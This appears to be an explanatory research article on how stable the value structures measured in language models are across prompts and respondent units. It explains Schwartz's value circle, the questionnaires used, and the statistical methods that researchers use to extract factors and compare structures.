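# How stable are the value structures measured in language models across prompts and population groups?

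## Values, questionnaires and language models as respondents

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text by computing which words are likely to come next. In the past few years, psychologists and computer scientists have given them the surveys that social scientists use to study what people care about, and have analysed the answers with the same statistics they would use on human answers. One of these methods, factor analysis, looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions that could explain why the answers to many questions are correlated. A researcher who finds such dimensions in a model's answers then has to ask whether they would reappear if the prompt were worded differently or the model answered as a different kind of person. Answering that question first requires some explanation of what a value is and what a questionnaire measures.

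### Value priorities and value structure

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person uses as a guide across many situations. Someone who values security considers it when choosing a job, a neighbourhood or a candidate to vote for, whereas a preference for window seats only affects where they sit on a train. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, list seven features that most psychological accounts of values share. The two most relevant here are that people hold their values in a fairly lasting order of importance, and that values affect behaviour through trade-offs, since acting on one value often means giving up something of another.

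The order of a group's values can stay the same while the trade-offs between them change, and vice versa. Suppose four colleagues in one office rate how much saving money and travel matter to them, from 1 to 6. Their ratings for saving and travel are 6 and 2, 5 and 3, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6. Both averages are 4, so as a group they care equally about the two, but those who rate saving higher rate travel lower. In a second office, the ratings are 6 and 6, 5 and 5, 3 and 3, and 2 and 2. Both averages are again 4, but those who rate saving higher also rate travel higher. The averages alone can't distinguish the two offices. If everyone in the first office lowered their travel rating by one point, the travel average would drop to 3, but the trade-off would stay the same.

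A group's *value priorities* describe which values score high and which score low on average. Its *value structure* is the pattern of correlations among those values, showing which rise together and which trade off. (A correlation runs from −1, as between saving and travel in the first office, to +1, as in the second.) Measuring structure requires several respondents who differ from one another. One person's questionnaire can show priorities, but correlations across people can't be calculated from it.

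### Schwartz's circle

Psychologists before Schwartz mostly drew up lists of values. Milton Rokeach's had 18 "terminal" and 18 "instrumental" values. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, first published in 1992, is mainly about how values are structured. He proposed that the motives behind values blend into one another like the colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide the circle into as many values as a study needs. He first divided it into ten. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. The table lists these by their part of the circle, so the last row is next to the first.

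| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction of thought (having one's own ideas), self-direction of action (deciding what one does), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| On the border | hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), power over people, power through wealth |
| On the border | face (keeping one's public image, avoiding humiliation) |
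| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) |
| On the border | humility |
| Self-transcendence | universalism (care for nature, concern for equality and justice, tolerance), benevolence (caring for one's own circle, being dependable) |

Values next to each other on the circle are compatible, meaning that a single action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, leaving a steady job to sail round the world serves stimulation and probably hedonism, but works against security. This arrangement produces two broad oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

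If the circular arrangement is right, the correlation between two values in questionnaire answers should fall as the distance between them on the circle grows. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) summarises human data as showing a positive correlation between achievement and power, and a negative one between conformity and self-direction, which are opposite each other on the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked the whole order with multidimensional scaling, which places the values as points on a plane so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. In their pooled data, the 19 values appeared in the predicted order with no reversals.

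Schwartz specifies only the order of the values around the circle. He does not claim that they are equally spaced or that the circle has only one valid pair of axes. Besides using the two oppositions above, researchers divide the circle into values with a personal or a social focus, or into growth and self-protection. Two analysts can therefore choose different axes and still agree on the structure.

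### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Researchers usually measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). An earlier survey of Schwartz's asked people to rate abstract words as guiding principles in their lives, but it worked less well with adolescents and people who had little schooling. The PVQ-RR instead consists of 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, that describe what matters to a person without using the word "value". For example, "It is important to him to form his views independently" measures self-direction of thought, and "It is important to him never to annoy anyone" measures interpersonal conformity. The version for women uses female pronouns.

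Respondents rate how similar the person described is to them on a labelled six-point scale, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The lowest rating that indicates any similarity is 3 ("a little like me").

The scale is deliberately uneven, with two steps for unlikeness and four for likeness. People tend to think it admirable to consider values important, so Schwartz put the finer distinctions where he expected the answers to fall. Some respondents also give high numbers more readily than others. To correct for this, researchers usually subtract each respondent's average over all items from their scores, a step called centring. A centred score above zero means that a value matters more to this person than their values do on average.

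The human reference data come from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that, across the groups, caring for close others typically ranked first, with a median centred score of 0.79, and power over people ranked last, at −1.40. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism filled most of the top places, with tradition and the two kinds of power at the bottom. This ranking of priorities is a separate finding from the circular arrangement of the values.

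It is a large data set, but hardly a portrait of humanity. Research teams in each country recruited their own respondents, mostly whoever was within reach, and the samples run from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. In Costa Rica the mean age was 19. Nor do all the values come through equally well. The three humility items hang together poorly: on the usual index of agreement among items, Cronbach's alpha, they passed the authors' threshold of 0.60 in only 4 of the 49 groups. A language model whose three humility answers disagree is doing what people do. (How far such scores allow comparisons between countries is a separate matter, and a difficult one.)

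### The World Values Survey

The other instrument often used in research on models is the World Values Survey, which started in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers give a standardised questionnaire to representative national samples, so its data are a much better basis than the PVQ-RR data for conclusions about whole populations. Its questions are also more concrete, covering religion, family, work, democracy, immigrants and the environment, whereas the PVQ-RR covers only general aims.

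The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a selection of the questions into the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first axis as running from traditional to secular-rational values, which reflects the role of religious doctrine in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely individuals plan their own lives. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values*, the questions for the first axis include how proud people are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination. Those for the second include questions on happiness and on taking political action. Each point on the map is a country's average.

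### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Researchers give the model the questionnaire as a *prompt*, the text that the model continues. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Their basic prompt closely followed the instructions for human respondents. It asked the model to rate how much the person described is like it, from 1 to 6, without elaborating, and then presented all 57 portraits together. They also presented the items one at a time to two of the models, and neither method produced value rankings consistently closer to the human ranking.

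The reply depends partly on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, here mostly digits, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 70 per cent and "4" a probability of 30 per cent. The software draws "4" in about 30 runs out of 100 at temperature 1 and in about 23 at 0.7. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely option, "5".

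Studying structure requires answers that vary between runs. If a hundred runs return the same numbers, there is no correlation to compute. Rozen and colleagues had this problem with one model, Gemma 2 27B, at temperature 0. A higher temperature restores some variation, but only between draws from a single set of probabilities, and it is far from obvious that this resembles the differences between people.

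Many researchers therefore use *persona prompts*, instructions to answer as a described person. Rozen and colleagues compared four kinds:

- a title and a surname, with surnames from five ethnic groups
- an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby, drawn at random
- a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model had written itself
- a "value anchor", which told the model to answer as a person committed to one value, such as obeying all rules and laws

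Some personas have little effect on a model's answers. When GPT-4 answered under different surnames at temperature 0.7, six of the 19 values had the same centred average, 0.65. One would expect this if the model gave nearly all of the eighteen items measuring those values the same rating, whatever the surname.

The researcher then has to turn the reply into data. The simplest way is to read the digits from the text, which is why the prompt forbids elaboration. This can fail. Gemma 2 27B, for example, returned nothing usable at temperature 0 when the prompt specified age, gender, occupation and hobby. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of AI systems, Johnson (2026) instead scored the answer options to World Values Survey questions by the probabilities the model assigned to them, and averaged over several paraphrases of each question. This gives a distribution over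 the answer options instead of a single number.

The answers to a questionnaire form a *response table*, with a column for each question and a row for each respondent. When people answer, each row is a person, but when models answer, a row may be a model, a repeated run, a persona or a version of the prompt, and the analyst has to decide which. Correlations between questions are calculated across rows, so this choice of *respondent unit* determines whether they describe variation across models, runs, personas or prompts.

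### Why the answer need not be a self-report

The PVQ-RR relies on respondents knowing, at least roughly, what they care about and being able to compare a portrait with it. A language model may not do this. Its "5" after "how much is this person like you" is a likely continuation of the text. The model may have produced it because the portrait matches some inner tendency, because people usually give that answer, or because its developers trained it to sound considerate. The number is the same in each case. Answers to a persona prompt are simpler to interpret, since the researcher has asked for somebody else's answers.

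A coherent pattern across many answers does not settle whether a model holds the values it expresses. When Rozen and colleagues used value anchors, prompts that mention a single value, models gave high scores to that value and its neighbours on the circle and low scores to the opposite values. The models had therefore learned how human values relate to one another, but a novelist knows this too and can write a convincing miser without being one. Pellert and colleagues studied the questionnaire's text without collecting any answers. They turned its 57 items into embeddings, lists of numbers by which a language model represents meaning, and compared them. After a correction for the phrasing that all items share, the similarities accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in how the 19 values relate to one another in human data. Much of the circle is therefore already present in the questionnaire's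 wording.

Johnson draws the most radical conclusion. She argues that a model holds no hidden answers and that the prompt helps create the answer it appears to uncover. Part of her evidence is that Google's PaLM and LaMDA models gave diverging answers in 2022 when she changed "how important" to "how unimportant" in questions about religion and family. Those models are now old, and people's answers also shift with wording, so the examples cannot show that no model has stable dispositions. They do, however, put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an answer reveals such a disposition. Rozen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the models they tested cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities when given only the questionnaire, because their answers either hardly varied or were contradictory on items for the same value.

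### Three claims about stability

People who call a model's values stable may mean any of three things. The first is that its average answers stay similar when the questions are repeated or reworded, with benevolence still ranking near the top and power near the bottom. The second is that its value structure stays the same, so that the same values rise together and the same ones trade off. The third is that the model has values that guide what it does.

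A language model can rank values much as people do without reproducing the circular structure of human values. Rozen and colleagues found that many combinations of model and prompt closely matched the human ranking, with rank correlations above 0.8, but the fit to the human circle varied far more. For Gemini Pro at temperature 0, the misfit was 0.11 with value anchors in the prompt and 0.71 with surnames, where 0 is a perfect match.

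The third claim needs evidence of what the model does in a *deployment context*, a task in which the choice is embedded, such as writing a news article or advising a customer. Questionnaire answers cannot provide this evidence, because a model could return the same 57 numbers every day and still write articles that bear no relation to them. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people's value scores relate to their behaviour, but using the same questionnaire does not make their results apply to language models.

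## From answers to factors: the steps and the choices

The analyst makes perhaps half a dozen decisions in reducing the response table to a short list of factors, and most of them can change the list. The first is what each row of the table represents.

### What a row stands for

If each row is a different model, the correlations between columns describe how models differ, for example whether those that rate tradition high also rate conformity high. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) built such a table from 50 models and 45 questionnaires. If each row is another run of one model, the correlations describe which answers vary together between runs. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 runs from each of three GPT models, to match the 401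 people they recruited. If the rows are personas, the correlations show how the answers vary with the person described. If the rows are versions of the prompt, they show which answers change together when the wording changes.

These correlations can differ, even in sign. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. The correlation between speed and mistakes would therefore be negative in a table with one row per typist and positive in a table with one row per session of a single typist, and both would be correct.

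Researchers have not agreed on the unit of analysis. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, found that some studies treat a model as an individual, some compare the distribution of its answers with a human population, and some generate personas. They argue that researchers should not make this choice ad hoc. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population to sample from. They concede that if a model is more like one person, its runs cannot reveal the structure they sought, because a questionnaire cannot be validated on a single individual.

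### Identical rows and related rows

If an item gets the same answer in every run, its correlation with any other item is undefined. A correlation is the covariance of two columns of answers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a column of identical answers has a standard deviation of zero. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. Other items were constant too, so Peereboom and colleagues had to leave the model out of the factor analysis.

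Answers may still vary a little at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes this variation to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates. Correlations computed from such differences would reflect these technical causes more than values.

Rows can also differ and still add little information. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what different companies' models have in common: overlapping training text, similar methods of later training, and "distillation ancestry", which means that developers trained some models on the output of others. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few originals. Personas have the same problem. A thousand personas made by inserting an age, a job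 and a hobby into one sentence differ only in those three details, and all thousand rows share any effect that the rest of the sentence has on the answers.

Survey statisticians can calculate how much precision an average loses when rows are correlated. If n rows come in clusters of m, and rows in the same cluster correlate at ρ, they estimate the average as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rows would. For example, if 25 models answer 30 times each and each model's runs correlate at 0.9, the 750 rows are equivalent to about 28 independent rows, hardly more than the number of models.

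Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, analysed exactly this table, one half at a time. Each half held 15 runs per model, so Contreras weighted every row by 1/15 to make each model count once. Contreras also repeated the analysis on the 25 models' average answers, then again leaving out each developer's models in turn. One of the five factors changed markedly without OpenAI's four models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), a study of creativity in language models, handles the problem more crudely by keeping one model per family for its statistical tests.

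### The factor model

Factor analysis treats each answer as the sum of a part that comes from the factors and a part that does not:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one respondent's answers, each minus the average answer to that question, and f is the list of the respondent's positions on the factors. Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each question and a column for each factor. The remainder, e, combines what is specific to each question with chance. Sühr and colleagues describe a loading as a regression coefficient, which is the number of points the answer rises when the factor rises by one unit.

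Nobody can observe f, so the model has to prove itself on the correlations. Suppose that the remainders are unrelated to the factors and to each other. The covariances among the questions must then be

ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

where Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors, Λ′ is Λ with rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the remainders. Two questions can therefore covary only through the factors. Take three portraits with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor, where every answer has a variance of 1. The model predicts correlations of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A fourth portrait loads 0.5 on another factor, which correlates at −0.5 with this one. Its predicted correlation with the first portrait is 0.8 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.2. The software works backwards from the observed correlations, searching for the loadings whose predictions come closest.

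The assumption that the remainders are unrelated is doubtful when a model fills in a whole questionnaire in one reply. The model reads its earlier answers when it produces the next one, so a "5" can make another "5" more likely whatever the question. The analysis would count this link as a factor. Asking every question in a fresh conversation, as Contreras did, removes this link. But if the prompt and settings stay the same, it also removes any real correlation across the runs of one model, because nothing then connects the answers within a run. With fresh conversations, the rows of the table therefore need to differ in something lasting, such as the model or the persona.

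### How many factors to keep

Analysts usually use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix to decide how many factors to keep. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one weighted combination of the questions, where each question has a variance of 1, so a combination with an eigenvalue of 5 has as much variance as five questions. They plot the eigenvalues in descending order on a scree plot and look for the point where the curve flattens. An old rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and Peereboom and colleagues applied it after inspecting the plot.

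That rule keeps too many factors, because unrelated columns still correlate a little by chance. In a table of 57 unrelated columns, the largest eigenvalue is about 3 with 100 rows and still about 1.5 with 1,000 rows.

*Parallel analysis* takes this into account. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes each table's eigenvalues, and averages them rank by rank, though some analysts use the 95th percentile instead. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random one of the same rank. Suppose the real eigenvalues begin 9.0, 4.1, 2.4 and 1.9, and the random ones begin 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.4. Parallel analysis keeps two factors, while the old rule keeps at least four.

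The comparison works only if the real rows are as independent as the random ones. For 240 questions and 375 independent rows, the largest random eigenvalue is a little over 3, but for 25 rows it is about 16. An analyst who has 15 runs from each of 25 models and simulates 375 independent rows will therefore set the threshold far too low. This may partly explain why parallel analysis gave Contreras 19 factors, most of them small by-products of the method. Contreras instead compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and settled on five.

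Other criteria leave similar room for judgement. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analyses answers that language models generated to a survey about learning. It started with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. For every model except GPT, the score kept improving as factors were added, up to the permitted maximum of ten, so the researchers turned to parallel analysis. For GPT, seven factors scored best, six second and eight third. The researchers chose six, partly because the theory behind the survey has five factors.

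### Rotation

Once the number of factors is fixed, infinitely many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Suppose two portraits load 0.6 on both factors, and two others load 0.6 on factor 1 and −0.6 on factor 2. An analyst would describe this as one general factor plus a contrast. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the first pair loads 0.85 on one factor and zero on the other, and the second pair does the reverse, so the same analyst would now describe two separate factors. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.72 within each pair and zero between pairs, so the analyst cannot use the answers to choose between them.

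Analysts usually choose the rotation that gives each question a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin allows them to correlate. The choice may matter little. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) tried both on the test scores of 29 models and got very similar results. The sign of a factor is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every loading on an "openness" factor turns it into a "conservation" factor and changes nothing else.

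Rotation is particularly awkward for Schwartz's values. It works best when questions cluster around a few axes, but his values are spread around a circle, so some will lie between the axes wherever they are placed.

### Principal components

Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead, and some call the resulting components factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed answers, chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. PCA has no separate remainder e, so its components mix variance unique to a single question with variance the questions share.

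This makes components look stronger than factors. If the answers to three questions all correlate with each other at 0.3, a single factor reproduces the correlations with loadings of 0.55 and accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. The first principal component of the same correlations has loadings of 0.73 and accounts for 53 per cent. The gap narrows as the number of questions grows, but it is still a reason not to compare percentages across studies that used different methods.

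PCA is practical because it can be run on almost any table, including one with fewer rows than columns. However, being able to compute a component from a few rows does not make it more likely to reappear in a new set of rows. Plisiecki and colleagues used factor analysis for questionnaires where the models with complete answers outnumbered the questions, and PCA for the rest. They did not standardise the answers for these PCAs, so the questions on which models differed most had the most influence.

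### Maps of values and groups of respondents

Multidimensional scaling represents values as points on a plane, without extracting factors. The analyst turns each correlation into a dissimilarity, for example 1 minus the correlation, and the software moves the points until the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. Schwartz's 19 values have 171 pairwise dissimilarities but only 38 coordinates to fit them with, so some mismatch, known as stress, nearly always remains. Pellert and colleagues used the ordinal version, which tries to preserve only the order of the dissimilarities.

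Only the distances on such a map have meaning, so the analyst can rotate or flip it. A map therefore suits a theory about the order of values around a circle much better than a search for axes does. But the software will draw a map from any correlations, even those among random numbers, so a map is evidence for Schwartz's circle only if the stress is low and the values appear in the order he predicted.

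Q-method correlates respondents across questions, so the number of questions serves as the sample size. Its factors are groups of respondents who answer alike. Suppose one persona rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 2, and another rates them 5, 4 and 1. Their ratings correlate at +1, although the second persona's are all one point lower, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. Q-method therefore groups respondents by their value priorities.

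Q-method's results on language models can look more impressive than they are, because most people and many models rank the values in a similar order. Most rows will therefore correlate strongly, and the method will return one large group that reflects this common ranking. The analyst has to subtract each question's average first to see how the respondents differ.

### When the factor is a habit of answering

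Some respondents agree with almost anything. Suppose a questionnaire contains the statements "It is important to me to follow rules" and "It is important to me to ignore rules". Let t be how much a respondent values rules and a the respondent's tendency to agree, both measured from the average. The answers are t + a and −t + a. If t and a are unrelated, each answer's variance is the variance of t plus the variance of a, and the covariance of the two answers is the variance of a minus the variance of t.

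| Variance of t | Variance of a | Covariance of the answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 |

If there is no tendency to agree, answers to the opposite statements correlate at −1, as they should. If the variance of agreement is three times that of the value, they correlate at +0.5. The first principal component is then proportional to the sum of the two answers, which is 2a. It accounts for 75 per cent of the variance but contains no information about rules. An analyst who looked only at the loadings might name it "concern with rules".

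Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same algebra to real answers. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory in which nearly half the items were reversed, so that agreeing indicates less of the trait. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the ordinary items with their average answers to the reversed ones. These correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models, which means that response style accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models. This style leaned towards the top of the scale in some models and towards the bottom in others.

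Most of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models had a weaker bias. The study also covers personality and risk-taking, so the percentages may not apply to values. Still, its results raise a concern about the PVQ-RR, which has no reversed items. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers were most consistent with one another where few or no items were reversed. On those instruments, Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as proof of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the agreement among items fell to about zero.

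Reversed items alone do not solve the problem. Researchers recode them before the analysis, which turns −t + a into t − a. The tendency to agree then raises scores on ordinary items and lowers them on reversed ones, which can produce a factor made up of one kind of item. When Peereboom and colleagues analysed their GPT runs, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items.

### What centring removes and what it adds

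The standard correction for the PVQ-RR is centring, which subtracts each respondent's average from their answers. In the example with the two statements about rules, that average is a, so the centred answers are t and −t. This removes the tendency to agree, and the correlation is −1 again.

The correlation would have been −1 whatever the two statements were about. Centred answers add up to zero in every row, so when one is above the respondent's average, the other must be below it by the same amount. The effect weakens as questions are added but never reaches zero. Take p unrelated scores, each with a variance of 1. After centring, each has a variance of 1 − 1/p, and each pair has a covariance of −1/p. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/(p − 1).

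For Schwartz's 19 values, this comes to about −0.06, which is small compared with the correlations researchers interpret. For four scores, it is −0.33. A researcher who condenses a questionnaire into four broad values, each measured with the same number of questions, and then centres the scores will find trade-offs among them even if the model's answers contain none. A study that claims some values oppose each other should therefore also report the size of the forced correlation.

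Pellert and colleagues had the same problem with embeddings, where each position in the list of numbers is treated as a respondent. The raw embeddings produced very few negative correlations because the items share so much phrasing. More appeared after they subtracted the average embedding of the 57 items, which is the same as centring each "respondent". Centring itself forces some negative correlation, but with this many items the effect is too small to explain the oppositions they found.

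Centring has other drawbacks. It removes real differences between respondents who care about many things and those who care about few. It does not correct for other response styles, such as a preference for the ends of the scale. It also makes each column an exact function of the others, so maximum-likelihood factor analysis, a widely used method, cannot run on the full table. An alternative is to leave the answers uncentred and model the tendency to agree as a separate factor on which every question has the same loading.

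### How many rows are enough

With 25 independent rows, the correlation between two unrelated questions will fall between −0.4 and +0.4 in 95 per cent of cases. With 400 rows, the range shrinks to about ±0.1. A questionnaire of 240 questions has 28,680 pairs, so with 25 rows some 1,400 of them would fall outside ±0.4 by chance. Contreras, who had 25 models and 240 questions, therefore set aside the usual rules about how many respondents are needed per question and judged the factors by whether they reappeared in other parts of the data.

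Burnell and colleagues had data from 29 models on 27 tests of ability. Their three factors were easy to interpret but fitted the correlations poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when the usual standard is at least 0.90. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample and checked the result with a Bayesian method that works better with few rows. A questionnaire about coping with stress in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues is an extreme case, because only two models gave complete answers. When there are only two rows and they differ on every remaining question, every correlation between questions is exactly +1 or −1.

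Running each model more often does not help with this. Thirty runs give a precise estimate of a model's average answers, but the sample is still only 25 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor methods require a sample from a population of respondents, and that nobody has a good definition of the population of language models. The methods also assume that the loadings are the same for every respondent in that population.

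### What a factor does not prove

A factor that remains after all these steps summarises correlations among answers. Peereboom and colleagues stress that finding a common factor doesn't show what trait is behind it or what caused the answers. A shared value would produce correlated answers, but so would a tendency to agree, similarly worded items, a persona prompt that mentions obedience, or a few models derived from the same earlier model.

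When the rows are models, a factor is a direction in which models differ, and nothing inside any single model has to correspond to it. For example, price, weight and engine power rise together across cars, so factor analysis would return a factor that one might call "size". That factor would summarize the car market well, but no part of any individual car would correspond to it.

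## How to tell whether two structures are the same

Suppose an analyst extracts five factors from a model's answers under one prompt and five from its answers under another. The software may order the factors differently, reverse some signs and rotate the axes, so two tables of loadings can look different and still describe the same structure. They can also look alike by chance. Researchers have several measures for telling these cases apart, but the measures are not all sensitive to the same differences.

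### Tucker's congruence

The psychologist Ledyard Tucker gave his name to the standard measure of factor congruence. It takes the loadings of the same questions on two factors, x and y, and computes

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The result ranges from −1 to +1. It equals 1 when one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other. A value near −1 usually means only that one factor's sign needs reversing.

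Four questions might have loadings x = (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1) on a factor in one sample and y = (0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6) in another. The products add up to 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 1.24, and the squares in each column add up to 1.50, so the congruence is 1.24 / 1.50 = 0.83. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.10. The first two questions load strongly in both samples, but the third loads strongly only in the first sample and the fourth only in the second. If the third is about obeying rules and the fourth is about helping friends, an analyst would be unlikely to give the two factors the same name.

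The numbers differ because a correlation subtracts each column's average first and congruence does not. Two factors therefore have higher congruence simply because all their loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one sample and the reverse order in the other give a congruence of 0.94 and a correlation of −1. This is a serious weakness where response style is strong. A tendency to agree gives every question of the PVQ-RR a positive loading, so two samples that share only this tendency can have first factors with a congruence close to 1.

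Replacing congruence with a correlation would not solve the problem. If every loading on both factors lies between 0.69 and 0.71, the factors are practically the same, but a correlation would reflect only differences in the second decimal place. Congruence also does not measure how strong a factor is. Halving every loading on one factor leaves congruence unchanged, although that factor then explains only a quarter as much variance.

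A common rule of thumb treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality, but not all language model researchers follow it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) uses 0.90 as the threshold for strong similarity, while *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) describes 0.85 as the conventional threshold for an identical structure.

### What shuffled questions would score

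A fixed cut-off does not account for how high the congruence would be by chance. The analyst can check this by keeping x fixed, shuffling the loadings in y among the questions, and computing the congruence again. In the example above, the loadings in y can be arranged in 24 orders. Their average congruence with x is 0.81, and eight reach 0.83 or more, so the observed value is no evidence that the two factors resemble each other.

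Chance values rise further when the analyst has to match the factors in one sample to those in the other, because the usual procedure picks the best-fitting pairs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer four questionnaires about work in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees, extracted three factors per questionnaire, and compared them with the factors from all 263 employees in their data. To account for the effect of matching, they shuffled the questions in each model's loadings 500 times and matched the factors again each time. A model passed if its congruence exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled values.

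| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Comparison with the shuffled values suggests stronger evidence of a match for work performance than for work engagement, although work engagement meets the 0.85 cut-off and work performance narrowly misses it. On work performance, every model with a usable factor solution passed the shuffled comparison, but seven models had no usable solution. On work engagement, ten models were within the range of chance, including Nemotron 3 Super, whose congruence of 0.856 is above the cut-off.

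Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors, but the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors too. A more likely reason is that a high score on any of the engagement items indicates more engagement. Shuffling the loadings changes little when nearly all of them are large and positive. Among the employees, Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 for the whole engagement questionnaire and 0.72 for work performance, which includes a set of items on counterproductive behaviour.

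Passing the test shows only that the match is better than random. A model that just gave similar answers to similarly worded questions would pass easily, and Pellert and colleagues recovered much of Schwartz's circle from the wording of the items alone.

### Aligning two maps

Congruence compares one factor at a time, so it doesn't suit Schwartz's circle or other maps where only the distances between points have meaning. For these, analysts use Procrustes alignment. They centre both maps on the same point, scale them to the same size, and find the rotation or reflection of the second map that minimises the sum of squared distances between matching points. The remaining distance is the misfit, usually reported on a scale from 0 to 1.

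A map might place openness to change in the north, self-transcendence in the east, conservation in the south and self-enhancement in the west. Rotating it by 90 degrees changes every coordinate, but the alignment reverses the rotation, so the misfit is 0. If openness to change and self-transcendence swap places and the other two values stay where they are, no rotation or reflection can match all four values to their original positions, and the misfit is 0.75.

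This example also shows that a match on four points is weak evidence that two structures are the same. If rotations and reflections count as the same arrangement, four values can be placed around a circle in only three different orders, so randomly placed labels would match perfectly one time in three. Schwartz's 19 values have more than three quadrillion possible orders. A study that recovers only his four broad groups has passed a far easier test than one that recovers the full circle, so Rozen and colleagues' comparisons of models with the human circle deserve more attention.

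Analysts also apply Procrustes alignment to tables of loadings, to remove arbitrary differences in rotation before they compute congruence. This is legitimate, but it tends to overstate agreement because the rotation is chosen to maximize fit. Even random loadings will agree somewhat after alignment, and the agreement increases with the number of factors per question. Shuffling the questions and aligning again shows how much of the fit comes from the alignment itself. A single misfit figure also doesn't show which values are misplaced. One value on the wrong side of the circle can produce the same figure as small displacements of all 19.

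### Drawing new respondents

Two structures can differ merely because they come from different respondents in the same population. To see how large such differences are, the analyst draws a new set of respondents from the table, repeats the factor analysis, aligns the result with the original and compares the loadings. Some analysts draw respondents with replacement, while others leave out a fraction of the rows or split the table in half.

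Maimon and colleagues compared factor structures from tests of ability. They extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks and measured the angle between corresponding factors in different solutions, counting 25 degrees or less as strong similarity. When they left out a random 30 per cent of the models, all eight factors stayed within 14 degrees of the originals. In a separate six-factor analysis of a leaderboard of embedding models, they compared one part of the models with the rest. The first three factors remained similar, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70 degrees.

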